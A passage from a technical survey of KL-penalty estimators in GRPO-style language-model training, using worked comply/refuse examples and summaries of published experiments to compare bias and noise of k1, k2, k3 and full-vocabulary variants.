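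A two-token response shows that training doesn't descend any other fixed penalty function either. Let θ_1 control only the first token, and θ_2 only the second token when the first is A. The average gradient for θ_1 doesn't depend on θ_2, because the gradient of a penalty in the loss leaves out a token's effect on later divergence. The average gradient for θ_2 does depend on θ_1, because it includes the probability that the policy chooses A. If both were gradients of one smooth function, the derivative of the first with respect to θ_2 would equal the derivative of the second with respect to θ_1. Here the former is zero and the latter generally isn't. k2 in the loss fails the same check, although its gradient is correct at each prefix.

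### An opening that complies or refuses

Suppose the reference model starts its answer to a harmful request with "comply" 95% of the time and "refuse" 5% of the time. Safety training has moved the policy to 1% "comply" and 99% "refuse". The reverse KL at this token is 2.9 nats. The table gives the gradient with respect to the logit of "refuse", the raw score that the model converts into a probability. A positive gradient means the penalty makes refusing less likely.

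| Sampled token | How often | Gradient, k2 in the loss | Gradient, k3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| comply | 1% | 4.51 | 93.1 |
| refuse | 99% | 0.030 | 0.0095 |
| Average | | 0.075 | 0.94 |

The k2 average, 0.075, is the true gradient of the reverse KL. With k3 the average is 0.94, more than twelve times as large, and about 99% of it comes from the 1% of samples that comply. About 85% of groups of 16 contain no such sample, and in those groups the penalty is about a hundredth of its average strength. A group with one compliant response has a mean gradient of 5.8, six times the average. The penalty therefore has little effect on most updates but occasionally pushes hard towards the opening that training was meant to remove.

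The reward pushes the other way, towards refusal, but with *DeepSeekMath*'s settings the penalty roughly balances it. Suppose a refusal earns 1 and compliance earns 0. In a group of 16 with one compliant response, normalization gives that response an advantage of −3.9. Its first token has r = 95, so at β = 0.04 the penalty adds 0.04 × 94 = 3.8, which cancels nearly all of the advantage. Averaged over all groups, the reward's gradient towards refusing is 0.037 and the penalty's gradient away from it is 0.038, so the policy would settle at roughly 1% compliance. With k2 in the loss, the penalty's gradient would be only 0.003, and the reward would keep suppressing compliance.

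This is a calculation, not an experimental result, and it assumes that the first token determines whether the whole response complies and that nothing limits the size of an update. Much training code caps the gradient, which would weaken the rare large updates more than the ordinary ones.

A floor of this kind is what a forward-KL penalty should produce. Tang and Munos give the policy that maximizes reward under such a penalty for a single choice among outcomes:

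π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (λ − R(y))

Here λ is a constant chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 1, then at β = 1 the better response ends up 2.4 times as likely as the other under the forward penalty, close to the 2.7 times under the reverse one. At β = 0.1, it ends up about 20 times as likely under the forward penalty and 22,000 times as likely under the reverse one. The worse response then has almost 5% of the probability under the forward penalty and less than 0.005% under the reverse one.

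Whether the floor is harmful depends on what the reference model does. If developers train for reasoning after safety training, the reference model would normally refuse harmful requests. If the new training suppressed those refusals, the same rare updates would restore them.

The penalty also can't restore a suppressed token unless that token is sampled. If the policy complied once in 10,000 samples, the average gradient would still be 0.95, but only about one in 600 groups of 16 would contain a compliant response. A short training run might never sample one, and then the penalty would have no restoring effect on that opening.

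### Dividing by response length

GRPO divides each response's terms by its length, so the penalty for a response is its average per token, not its sum. The first token has a weight of 1/20 in a 20-token refusal and 1/500 in a 500-token answer, so for the same r its effect is 25 times weaker in the longer response. A longer response therefore dilutes a large divergence confined to its opening.

The division also applies to the policy-gradient term, so it doesn't change the ratio of reward to penalty at any token. In the comply/refuse example, if compliance is 500 tokens long and refusal is 20, the division shrinks both average gradients about 400-fold and leaves the balance near 1%. It does give tokens in short responses more influence on the shared parameters than tokens in longer responses in the same batch.

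Some later recipes divide by the total number of tokens in the group instead. For a group with fifteen 20-token refusals and one 500-token compliant answer, that total is 800.

| Divisor | Weight of a refusal's first token | Weight of the compliant answer's first token |
|---|---|---|
| Each response's own length | 1/320 | 1/8,000 |
| All tokens in the group | 1/800 | 1/800 |

Switching to the group total makes the rare pull from the compliant answer ten times stronger and the pulls from the refusals two and a half times weaker. If a recipe used the group total and kept k3 in the loss, its updates would vary more from batch to batch.

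### When the choice of estimator shows up in training

Tang and Munos tested the gradients in three settings. The simplest was their simulation with 100 possible outcomes, few enough to compute the exact gradient and optimum. They initialized the policy and the reference model randomly, drew four samples per update and repeated each experiment 100 times. As the number of samples grew, the error in k2's gradient kept falling, while the error in k3's gradient levelled off at its bias.

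When Tang and Munos tried only to reduce the reverse KL, differentiating k3 worked, though more slowly than differentiating k2, because the forward and reverse KL reach zero at the same policy. The bias mattered more once they added a reward. With k2, the policy moved towards the intended optimum and came closer when each update used 16 or 64 samples. With k3, it stalled some distance from that optimum, and further tests showed it approaching the optimum of the forward-KL objective instead.

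Tang and Munos then trained Llama 3 8B on 7,500 MATH problems, with a reward for matching the correct answer. Differentiated k1, whose gradient averages to zero, gave the least reward for a given drift from the reference model. k2 and k3 gave similar rewards at similar KLs. Tang and Munos suspect this is because the policy stayed so close to the reference model that the forward and reverse KL were nearly equal. They say longer training, which would move the policy further, might reveal a difference between k2 and k3, but they did not test this.

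In the third experiment, the distance was large from the start. Tang and Munos trained an 8B Llama model to imitate a 70B one on the same problems, using the 70B model as the reference. The reverse KL fell steadily with k2 in the loss and hardly changed with k3. The comparison somewhat favours k2, since k2 targets the reverse KL. However, k3 had lowered the reverse KL in the 100-outcome test, so the difference in target may not fully explain the result. Noise from very large values of r is another possible explanation.

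The results on mathematics may not carry over to safety training. A response with a modest total KL can still contain one token to which the two models assign very different probabilities, as at the opening in the comply/refuse example. The estimators differ at such a token. Tang and Munos did not break their results down by position.

*KDRL* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combined GRPO with imitation of a teacher model, training a 1.5-billion-parameter student on mathematics with a 7-billion-parameter teacher in place of the reference model. Using k2 or k3 in the loss gave similar training rewards, but k2 did better on the AIME 2024 competition, by 1.4%. The gain is small for a test of 30 problems, but k2 also did better in the Llama distillation. Responses grew longer with k2, which Xu and colleagues attribute to faster convergence on the teacher. When they added the log-ratios to the reward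 before GRPO's normalization, training collapsed early.

*OPD Before RL* (2026) compared differentiated k3 with a forward KL computed from the teacher's most probable tokens, on science questions graded against a rubric. Both runs used the same student, teacher, data and random seed. The forward-KL run had higher scores at most checkpoints and higher entropy at all of them. The paper calls the k3 run a reverse-KL implementation, but by Tang and Munos's result, its average gradient at each prefix is also that of the forward KL. If so, the two runs had nearly the same target and differed mainly in whether they estimated it from many tokens at every position, as the forward-KL run did, or from only the sampled token. The result would then be evidence about the harm from k3's noise rather than about the direction of the KL, although a single comparison can't establish that.

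Computing the KL over many tokens can still make training unstable. Xu and colleagues tried a reverse KL restricted to the teacher's top tokens, and the student became unstable and repetitive. They suspect the cause was excessive penalties on tokens outside that set. A forward KL averages over the teacher's choices, so it has no terms for those tokens.

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* describes a combination called k3+, which computes k3's value but backpropagates k2's gradient. This gives programmers k3's value in their logs and a correct gradient at each prefix. On samples from an older policy, k2's gradient is generally less biased than k1's or k3's.

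### Bug or design choice

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, treat the direction of the KL as one of several design choices. They also show that the average of k3 is the unnormalized KL, a version of the divergence that allows distributions to have different totals. For ordinary probability distributions, whose totals are both one, it equals the usual KL. For each design choice, they derive a loss whose gradient matches that of the stated objective. GRPO's penalty also fails to meet this standard, because it lacks the importance weight needed for samples from an older policy.

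Tang and Munos cite this work but disagree with its framing. They argue that differentiating k3 to enforce a reverse KL is a bug rather than a design choice. Both papers find that GRPO's loss doesn't have the gradient of its stated objective, so they disagree less than this suggests. Tang and Munos have the better case on whether it is a bug, because *DeepSeekMath* names KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) as the quantity it penalizes, and its account of the penalty never presents the forward KL as a choice.

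A forward KL isn't necessarily a worse penalty when chosen deliberately. Zhang and colleagues trained models on mathematics with both directions, using their policy-gradient losses and an 8,000-token context. On AIME 2024, the forward version finished at 59.1% and the reverse version at 57.1%. On AIME 2025, the forward version finished at 48.3% and the reverse version at 50.7%. Both scored higher than GRPO, which finished at 37.5% and 33.5%, but the new methods also used different clipping and a different selection of training problems, so the gap can't be attributed to the penalty alone.

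Their forward KL also avoids the rare, huge updates. They sample from a recent copy of the policy, which also serves as the reference model and is refreshed during training. A token that the new policy has suppressed therefore still appears as often as the reference model would produce it. In the comply/refuse example, sampling from the reference model would give the same average gradient of 0.94 but reduce the largest contribution from any one sample from 93 to 0.98. The unevenness in GRPO comes from estimating a forward KL with samples from the policy, which rarely produces the tokens that contribute most to that KL.

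### Which recipes keep the penalty

Many developers of reasoning models avoid the problem by removing the KL penalty. *Harder Is Better* (2026) credits this step to two 2025 papers, including the paper on DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO. Both papers also replaced division by each response's length with a token-level loss. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) follows DAPO's objective, dividing by the total number of tokens and omitting the penalty to encourage exploration. *AgentMath* (2025) omits it for the same reason but keeps the division by each response's length, as does *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), a recipe for models that call external tools. Xu and colleagues replaced GRPO's penalty towards the frozen reference model with one towards a teacher.

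These are recipes for mathematics, and several of them score answers with a rule instead of a learned reward model. One of the main arguments for the penalty is that it keeps the policy where the reward model is reliable, and this argument is weaker when a rule does the scoring. Without the penalty, the loss doesn't keep the policy close to the reference model at any token, so any pattern of early and late changes along the response must come from the reward, the data or the starting model.

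The original form appears to be common where the penalty is still used. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from this kind of training, says that nearly every GRPO implementation gets the gradient wrong. It advises developers to put the penalty in the reward until their libraries correct k3. It also says that k3 in the loss barely regularizes at a reasonable β. That fits promoted tokens and most batches, but not a batch that contains a heavily suppressed token.

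*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), from the company that introduced GRPO, keeps the penalty in the loss and corrects k3 for samples drawn from an older policy. Its developers also found that the best penalty strength varies by domain.

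## Correcting the estimator for rarely sampled tokens

*DeepSeek-V3.2* attributes unstable training partly to k3, which can produce arbitrarily large updates for tokens that the policy has suppressed. According to the paper, these updates are noisy and accumulate until they degrade later samples. It reweights the sampled token to fix this. Other researchers estimate the KL at each position from several tokens or from the whole vocabulary. Some of these changes alter the average update for a token, while others only reduce the noise around it. The distinction matters because larger batches also reduce noise but can't correct a wrong average.

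### An importance weight on k3

Large training runs are rarely on-policy. DeepSeek's code generates a large batch of responses, splits it into mini-batches and makes an update on each one, so after the first update the samples come from an older policy, π_old. The paper multiplies k3 by an importance weight, the usual correction for samples from the wrong distribution:

- before: r_t − 1 − log r_t
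- after: w_t · (r_t − 1 − log r_t), where w_t = π_θ(y_t | prefix) / π_old(y_t | prefix)

Averaging over the older policy's tokens means summing π_old · w_t · k3_t over the vocabulary. The π_old factors cancel and leave the average under the current policy. The weight also changes the gradient, because it contains θ:

∇(w_t · k3_t) = w_t · [k3_t + (1 − r_t)] · ∇log π_θ(y_t | prefix) = −w_t · log r_t · ∇log π_θ(y_t | prefix)

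The k3_t in the brackets comes from differentiating the weight, and 1 − r_t comes from differentiating k3. When they are added, the linear r_t terms cancel, leaving −log r_t. This happens even with fresh samples, where the weight equals 1, because the weight's gradient is still the score. Differentiating the weight therefore restores the score-function term that GRPO leaves out.

The earlier example of a harmful request, which the reference model answers with "comply" 95% of the time, shows how large these effects are. Suppose the policy complied 1% of the time when it produced the samples, and an update has since lowered this to 0.5%. The table gives the gradient with respect to the logit of "refuse", where a positive value means the penalty makes refusing less likely. At this prefix, the true gradient is 0.041 for the reverse KL and 0.945 for the forward KL.

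| Penalty in the loss | Sample is "comply" (1%) | Sample is "refuse" (99%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1, no weight | −0.995 | 0.005 | −0.005 |
| k2, no weight | 5.2 | 0.015 | 0.067 |
| k3, no weight | 188 | 0.005 | 1.89 |
| k3, weight treated as a constant | 94 | 0.005 | 0.945 |
| k3, weight differentiated | 2.6 | 0.015 | 0.041 |

Without an importance weight, every estimator has the wrong average gradient. k2's is 1.6 times as large as it should be, and k3's is twice as large as even the forward KL's. k1's gradient averages to zero on fresh samples, but here it pushes the policy further in whatever direction it has moved since sampling.

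*EMA Policy Gradient* distinguishes two effects of DeepSeek's weight. Treated as a constant, the weight corrects for old samples, but k3's gradient still targets the forward KL. The target becomes the reverse KL only if the weight is differentiated too, so DeepSeek's claim of an unbiased gradient depends on letting the gradient flow through the weight. For fresh samples, *EMA Policy Gradient* makes the same change by multiplying k3 by π_θ divided by a frozen copy of itself. This factor always equals 1, but its gradient is the score. The gradient of the product equals the gradient of k2 on every sample. Likewise, the gradient of DeepSeek's corrected term equals that of k2 multiplied by a constant weight.

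DeepSeek's correction changes both the average gradient and the noise. The paper describes the large weights on rare tokens as noise, but they also make up most of the forward KL's average gradient, and more sampling would not remove them. In the comply/refuse example, the corrected penalty would be as weak as k2 and could not hold compliance at about 1%. For the same reason, it would do less than plain k3 to restore refusals that a later reasoning run suppressed.

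The corrected pull on a token also weakens as the policy becomes less likely to sample it. If the probability of complying had fallen to 0.1% since sampling, the coefficient on the score would be −949 with plain k3 and −0.7 with the correction.

DeepSeek supports the correction with this argument about gradients, but its account of the method does not compare training runs with and without it. The model's results don't isolate the correction's effect either, because the recipe includes several other stabilizing changes. DeepSeek also reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better in domains such as mathematics.

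### Prefixes from an older policy

A per-token weight corrects the choice of token at a given prefix, but not how often each prefix occurs, which still reflects the older policy. The estimate therefore gives too much weight to prefixes that the current policy generates less often than the older one did, and too little to those it generates more often.

The error depends on the token's position. The first token's prefix is the prompt alone, so the weighted gradient of the per-token KL is unbiased there. At the hundredth token, a full correction would also multiply by the ratios of the 99 tokens before it. Any remaining bias therefore affects later parts of the response, and the correction is most accurate in the opening, where refusals are usually decided.

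Shah and colleagues note that none of the penalty configurations they study is unbiased on off-policy samples. Correcting the whole-response KL exactly requires weighting each response by the product of its token ratios, which varies widely. For example, if the tokens' log-ratios are independent and each has a standard deviation of 0.1, their sum over 500 tokens has a variance of 5. If that sum is roughly normal, 1,000 weighted responses carry about as much information as seven on-policy ones. Per-token weights avoid this problem but leave the bias in the prefixes uncorrected.

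DeepSeek limits the damage from old samples with a mask. It drops a response from the policy-gradient term if the response has a negative advantage and the average of log(π_old/π_θ) over its tokens exceeds a threshold. The mask does not cover the KL term, so a dropped response affects the update only through the KL penalty. Averaging over tokens also means the test barely responds to changes in the opening. If the probability of the first token alone falls tenfold, the average rises by 0.115 in a 20-token response and by less than 0.005 in a 500-token one.

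### Gradient spikes in diffusion language models

Published training curves show k3 producing the spikes that DeepSeek describes, though for a different kind of model. In *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, Ou, Han and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion language models, which start from a fully masked response and fill in tokens over many steps, not necessarily from left to right. One can't readily compute the probability these models give each token based on the ones before it, so Ou and colleagues treated the whole response as one action and replaced its log-probability with a lower bound that they could estimate.

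They put each of the three estimators in the loss and trained on small Sudoku puzzles. With k3, the estimate and the size of the gradient had rare but extreme spikes, and the reward stayed low. With k2, both were steady, and the reward reached the highest level of the three. With k1, there was some early progress before the reward collapsed to zero.

Ou and colleagues attribute the k1 collapse to the estimator's zero average gradient, which leaves the policy unconstrained. Reusing old samples may have made the collapse worse. The run used each batch for eight updates, and after the first update, the gradient step on k1 lowers the probability of the sampled responses. That would also help explain why the run's KL estimates fell far below zero.

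As in the GPT-2 test by Amini and colleagues, r here compares whole responses, so the k3 result is weak evidence about token-level training. A log-ratio of 0.02 per token gives an r of 1.02 for a single token, but over 256 tokens it adds up to about 5, which makes r about 167. Ou and colleagues also swapped k3 for k2 in an older method that works token by token. Accuracy went from 26.7% to 26.3% for responses of 128 tokens, from 24.1% to 23.1% at 256, and from 15.9% to 18.8% at 512. The choice of estimator therefore mattered a great deal where r was routinely large, but hardly at all where r probably stayed near 1. This suggests looking for a difference in token-level safety training at the few tokens whose probabilities have changed most.

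### Using the whole vocabulary

The noise at rare tokens arises because the code uses only the token it happened to sample. Amini and colleagues replace k1 at each position with its average over every token that the policy could have chosen there:

Σ_t Σ_v π_θ(v | prefix_t) · log[π_θ(v | prefix_t) / π_ref(v | prefix_t)]

The inner sum runs over the vocabulary and gives the exact KL at that prefix, so only the prefixes are sampled. This is an example of Rao–Blackwellization, a standard technique that replaces a random quantity with its average given part of the sample. It leaves the overall average unchanged, because averaging the conditional averages over prefixes gives the original average. It can't increase the variance, because it removes the variation among tokens at each prefix and adds none.

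In a GPT-2 test on film reviews, the standard deviation of a single-sample estimate was 0.16 with k1 and 0.11 with the corrected estimator. This roughly halves the variance, so one response gives about the same precision as two with k1. The correction does not remove the variation among prefixes. A version of k3 that used the best multiplier on its r − 1 term, instead of Schulman's multiplier of 1, did no better than k1.

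For training, Amini and colleagues derive a gradient that also covers the effect of each token on later positions:

∇KL = E[ Σ_t ( ∇KL_t + KL_t · ∇log π_θ(y_1 … y_{t−1} | x) ) ]

KL_t is the exact divergence at position t. The two terms are the own-token and later parts of the gradient, so the gradient estimate has the same average as with k1 in the reward, but less noise. In the 100-token example, the sum of the later penalties had a standard deviation of about 1.4 with k1. With the exact KL, that sum is always 0.99 if the KL is 0.01 at every later prefix the policy can reach.

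Amini and colleagues ran fine-tuning five times with each gradient estimate. The k1 runs varied widely in final reward and KL, while the full-vocabulary runs consistently reached high reward with moderate KL. They then trained 18 models with each estimate, with β from 0.01 to 0.1, and looked for models that no other model beat on both reward and KL. Models trained with the full-vocabulary estimate made up 76% of these, and 95% of those with a KL below 5. Since both estimates have the same average, the gain must come from lower noise. The experiments used a small model and a sentiment classifier as the reward, so the size of the gain may not carry over to larger systems.

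The correction takes little extra computation because the model already produces the full distribution to sample from it, but memory remains an obstacle. *EMA Policy Gradient* reports that modern vocabularies have 130,000 to 260,000 tokens. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and four bytes per entry, storing the full distributions for a 10,000-token response takes 6 gigabytes for each model.

### The most probable tokens and a sampled tail

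Most of those entries have almost no probability. *EMA Policy Gradient* computes the sum exactly for the k most probable tokens and estimates the rest from one extra token, z, drawn from outside that set:

Σ_{v in top k} π_θ(v) · log[π_θ(v) / π_ref(v)] + s · k1(z) − Δ

Here s is the total probability outside the top k. The average of s · k1(z) over draws of z equals the part of the sum that the top k leaves out, so the value is unbiased for any k. The code computes the gradient of the tail term as k1 times the score.

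The last term, Δ, is always zero and is included only for its gradient. Differentiating π_θ(v) · log[π_θ(v)/π_ref(v)] gives ∇π_θ(v) times the log-ratio, plus a separate ∇π_θ(v). These separate terms sum to zero over the whole vocabulary, because probabilities sum to 1, but not over the top k alone. There they would push probability from the top tokens into the tail, whatever probabilities the reference model assigns. The gradient of Δ removes them. In the original comply/refuse example, where the policy complies 1% of the time, omitting Δ with k = 1 would raise the gradient from 0.075 to 0.085.

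The same method works for the forward KL, with the top tokens and the extra draw taken from the reference model. A token that the policy has made very rare may fall outside the policy's top k, but the forward version always includes it if the reference model gives it high probability. The next table compares the estimates at the first token of the comply/refuse example, using fresh samples.

| Estimate, differentiated in the loss | Gradient when every response in the group refuses | Average gradient |
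|---|---|---|
| k3 | 0.0095 | 0.94 |
| k2, or k3 with a differentiated weight | 0.030 | 0.075 |
| Reverse KL, whole vocabulary or top k with tail | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Forward KL, whole vocabulary or top k with tail | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Replacing k2 with the exact reverse KL, or k3 with the exact forward KL, removes the dependence on sampling a rare compliant response without changing the average. Replacing k3 with the exact reverse KL also removes this dependence, but it changes the average.

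*EMA Policy Gradient* tested these options by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search engine. In all but the first row below, the reference model was a moving average of the policy's weights.

| Penalty | Average accuracy on seven datasets |
|---|---|
| k3, fixed reference model | 31.2% |
| k3 | 34.8% |
| Top-k reverse KL | 36.4% |
| Top-k reverse KL, plus Δ as a bonus for varied output | 42.5% |
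| Top-k forward KL | 42.3% |

On nearly on-policy samples, k3 and the top-k forward KL have the same average gradient at each prefix, so the forward KL's 7.5-point gain over k3 is mostly evidence that lower noise helps. Most of the gain came from the four datasets that require several steps of search, and the gain on TriviaQA was only 0.3 points. The top-k reverse KL also reduced the noise, but it changed the target and gained just 1.6 points over k3. It caught up with the forward KL once the developers deliberately added back Δ, which moves probability from the top tokens to rarer ones. On this task, lower noise therefore helped most when rare tokens also remained available.

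The experiment has limited implications for safety training because its reference model changes during training. A token that the policy suppresses for long enough becomes rare under the reference model too, so the KL penalty's pull towards that token fades, whereas it would persist with a frozen reference model.

The extra token z made little difference at k = 32. Dropping the tail from the forward version lowered the result from 42.3% to 42.2%. In the reverse version with the bonus, using the response's own token instead of a separate draw gave 41.6% rather than 42.5%. Storing 32 probabilities and their token IDs per position takes a few megabytes for a 10,000-token response, so getting most of the benefit of the full vocabulary requires very little memory.

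### Fresh draws at each prefix

Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, draws M extra tokens at each prefix and averages their log-ratios. His KL runs from the policy that generated the data to the policy in training, with no frozen reference model:

KL(π_old ‖ π_θ) ≈ (1/M) · Σ_j log[π_old(v_j | prefix) / π_θ(v_j | prefix)], with each v_j drawn from π_old

The average is the KL by definition. Plain automatic differentiation also gives the correct gradient, because π_old does not depend on θ and so no score-function term is needed. Each draw is a single token and requires no further text or reward. The code stores M token IDs and their log-probabilities at each position.

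The extra draws must be independent of the response. Zhang uses the KL to correct the gradient of each sampled token, and if that token served as its own extra draw, the correction would cancel its learning signal. One version of his method squares a quantity that contains the estimate. Using the same draws in that quantity and in its derivative would bias the gradient, so the code pairs each draw with the average of the others, which requires at least two draws per prefix. The paper's main argument is mathematical, and Zhang lists large-scale experiments as future work.

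With a frozen reference model, fresh draws from the current policy would reduce the noise in k2's gradient without changing its average. They would help only moderately with rare tokens. Drawing eight extra first tokens for each of 16 responses, in addition to the responses' own, would raise the chance of seeing "comply" at least once from 15% to about 77%. If the policy complied only once in 10,000 samples, the chance would be 1.4% even with the extra draws.

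Zhang also analyses a shortcut that needs less compute, which keeps the top tokens and merges all others into a single category. It underestimates the KL by exactly the divergence inside that category. If the policy made one tail token a hundred times rarer and gave its probability to other tail tokens, the merged category's total probability would not change, so neither would the penalty. The sampled tail in *EMA Policy Gradient* would capture the change on average.

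### Clamping and truncation

Capping extreme values is simpler than any of these methods, but it changes the average. Clamping negative values of k1 to zero, as AlpacaFarm did, affects only suppressed tokens. With k1 in the reward, a compliant sample normally receives a bonus of 4.55β. The clamp removes this bonus, which reduces the average pull towards complying from 0.075 to 0.030.

Capping large values of k3 in the loss has a more drastic effect, because automatic differentiation gives a capped value a gradient of zero. With a cap of 10, for example, any token that the policy has made more than about 14 times rarer contributes no gradient. In the comply/refuse example, the average gradient would fall from 0.94 to 0.009. Limiting the log-ratio before computing k3 also makes the gradient zero beyond the limit. Capping the gradient of the whole update is milder, since it shrinks a large update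 without changing its direction.

Combining such a cap with DeepSeek's correction can make the penalty push the policy away from the reference model. In the corrected gradient, the derivative of k3 normally cancels most of the derivative of the weight. Once k3 reaches the cap, its derivative is zero, leaving 10 · w_t times the score, which makes the rare token even rarer. With fresh samples, the average gradient in the example would change sign, from 0.075 to −0.069. Code that uses the weight should therefore leave k3 uncapped or compute the coefficient −w_t · log r_t directly.

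Truncated sampling can remove rare tokens before any estimator is applied. Top-p sampling keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a total probability p. With p = 0.95, a policy that refuses 99% of the time would never sample "comply". *DeepSeek-V3.2* recommends truncated sampling because it keeps extremely improbable tokens out of training, and applies the same truncation to the policy when computing the update. If "refuse" is the only token left, its probability is 1 whatever the parameters are, so a penalty on the sampled token has no gradient. *EMA Policy Gradient* takes its top tokens and tail from the distribution before truncation, so its penalty would still act on the choice between complying and refusing.

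## A controlled comparison of estimator and placement

Most of the comparisons so far changed the estimator and kept the penalty in the loss. Shah and colleagues varied both, training models with k1 and k3, each in the reward and in the loss. The formulas predict a different average gradient for each of the four combinations. The third column below gives its value in the comply/refuse example, where the reference model refuses 5% of the time and the policy 99%. A positive number means the gradient pulls the policy back towards complying.

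| Configuration | Average gradient of the penalty | Comply/refuse example | Training on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Reverse KL of the whole response | 0.075 | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | 0 | Often unstable |
| k3 in the reward | Reverse KL minus forward KL | −0.87 | Collapse |
| k3 in the loss | Forward KL at each prefix | 0.94 | Stable |

Shah and colleagues left k2 out of the grid because they included only estimators whose value is unbiased. This makes one of their results harder to interpret.

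### A model with a known gradient

Shah and colleagues first checked the gradients on a model small enough to solve exactly. It writes sequences of zeros and ones, and the probability that the next token is a 1 is

p_t = σ(a + b · c_{t−1})

where c_{t−1} is the number of ones so far and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The reference model has the same form with its own values of a and b. With only two parameters to train, the reverse KL and its gradient have exact formulas.

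The parameter b makes this a better test than a single choice among outcomes. If b is positive, a 1 at the first position raises the chance of a 1 at every position after it, so an early token affects the divergence at later positions. An estimator can be right at every prefix and still get the gradient for b wrong.

For each configuration, they estimated the gradient in 200 trials, each with 1,000 samples. Only k1 in the reward gave estimates that averaged to the true gradient. Using k1 in the loss gave relatively low variance but a large bias, which is expected because that estimate averages to zero whatever the true gradient is.

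### Training on mathematics problems

In their main experiments, Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They tracked accuracy on the 5,000 test problems. The code divided the objective by the number of tokens in the batch, so a token's weight did not depend on the length of its response.

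With k1 in the loss, training was unstable for both models at several values of β. The paper's text lists only two stable cases, Qwen at β = 0.05 and β = 0.1, but a figure caption contradicts it about β = 0.1. Where training was stable, the results were close to those with no penalty. With k3 in the reward, both models collapsed partly or completely at every β tested (0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1). Training was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss, and both setups scored higher with a smaller β.

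Shah and colleagues compared the two stable configurations, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss, on a wider set of tests, using Qwen models trained for 250 steps. Placing k1 in the reward did better on every test. For Qwen at β = 0.05, its average relative improvement over k3 in the loss was 6.21% on mathematics and 19.06% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. A 19% relative improvement would raise a score of 50 to about 60. For Llama, the gain was larger on mathematics (15.94%) than outside it (3.65%).

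The paper presents this as evidence that an unbiased gradient gives better out-of-distribution performance. Both models gain from using k1 in the reward, which supports some advantage for it. The sizes of the gains don't support a special benefit outside the training domain, since only one model shows it.

### Why k1 in the loss is unstable

Differentiating β · k1 has the same effect as subtracting β from the advantage of every token in every response. On fresh samples, its contribution to the gradient averages to zero, but it adds noise in proportion to β.

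Suppose the policy solves a problem half the time, and correct answers have an advantage of 0.5 and wrong ones −0.5. At β = 0.05 these become 0.45 and −0.55, a small change. At β = 1 they become −0.5 and −1.5. Every update then lowers the probability of the tokens it sampled, including those in correct answers, and only the average over many batches still favours the correct ones.

Shah and colleagues suggest this added variance as a potential explanation, and it fits the Qwen runs, where smaller values of β did little harm. It doesn't explain why Llama was more fragile. It may explain why Tang and Munos, who report a β of 0.001 for their MATH comparison, describe differentiated k1 as inefficient rather than unstable. At that β the extra noise is tiny, but the penalty still doesn't restrain the policy.

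### Why k3 in the reward collapses

With the penalty in the reward, the code multiplies k3 by the score. Since k3 is k1 + (r − 1), the product has two parts. The k1 part gives the gradient of the reverse KL. The other part, r − 1 times the score, is the gradient of k3 in the loss with its sign reversed, so at each prefix it averages to minus the forward-KL gradient. For the whole response, the penalty's average gradient is therefore

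∇KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) − E[ Σ_t ∇KL( π_ref(· | prefix) ‖ π_θ(· | prefix) ) ]

with the prefixes held fixed in the second term. The appendix of Shah and colleagues reaches the same expression and identifies the second term as the bias. That term has no later part. At every prefix r_t averages to 1, so multiplying it by the score of an earlier token gives zero on average. The unwanted push therefore falls on the token where the two models disagree, while the correct part of the gradient still spreads to the tokens before it.

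In the comply/refuse example, the sum is 0.075 − 0.94, or about −0.87, and the penalty drives the policy further towards refusing. A sampled response that opens with "comply" has a k3 of 89 at that token, while one that opens with "refuse" has a k3 of 2. Subtracting β times k3 from the reward therefore penalizes complying far more than refusing, and the update makes complying even rarer, although the reference model would comply 95% of the time. k1 for "comply" is −4.6, so subtracting β times k1 instead adds a bonus of 4.6β. k3 is never negative, so in the reward it can't give such a bonus to a token that the policy has suppressed.

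The push doesn't always point away from the reference model. The next table shows the formula's results for the same example at different stages of training, with the reference model's refusal rate fixed at 5%.

| The policy refuses | Reverse-KL gradient | Forward-KL gradient | k3 in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.249 | 0.150 | 0.099 |
| 50% | 0.736 | 0.450 | 0.286 |
| 80% | 0.693 | 0.750 | −0.057 |
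| 95% | 0.280 | 0.900 | −0.620 |
| 99% | 0.075 | 0.940 | −0.865 |

At first the penalty restrains the policy, though less than it should. Past about 78% refusals, its gradient changes sign and pushes the policy towards even more refusals, with a force that grows as the policy moves further. The penalty would still pull back a policy that moved the other way, from a confident reference model towards a more even choice. If the reference model gives a token 0.9 and the policy gives it 0.6, the gradient is −0.13, which has the right sign but is less than a third of the correct size. The danger is therefore at tokens where training makes the policy nearly certain of a choice that the reference model rarely made. An opening that safety training has changed from compliance to refusal is one example, although nobody appears to have trained for refusals with k3 in the reward.

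The size of the penalty matters as well as its direction. Shah and colleagues write the advantage with the sum of k3 over the whole response, so one extreme token lowers the advantage of every token in the response. At β = 0.05, the smallest value in their MATH runs, a k3 of 89 subtracts about 4.5 points, while a correct answer adds 1. A single token that the policy has made about 24 times rarer is enough to cancel that reward. They attribute the collapse to high bias and high variance together, which these numbers make plausible even at the smallest β.

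A smaller β can apparently avoid the collapse in some runs. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* used k3 in the advantage at β = 0.01, and its 1.7-billion-parameter model scored about as well as it did with k1. But a low β doesn't guarantee stability, since k3 in the reward was unstable in Shah and colleagues' asynchronous runs at β = 0.005.

### Putting the penalty in both places

According to the derivation, adding k3 to both the reward and the loss should cancel the forward-KL terms and leave the correct gradient (−0.87 + 0.94 ≈ 0.075 in the example). Shah and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B for 150 steps at β = 0.1, with every sample drawn from the current policy. They repeated the training with k1 in place of k3.

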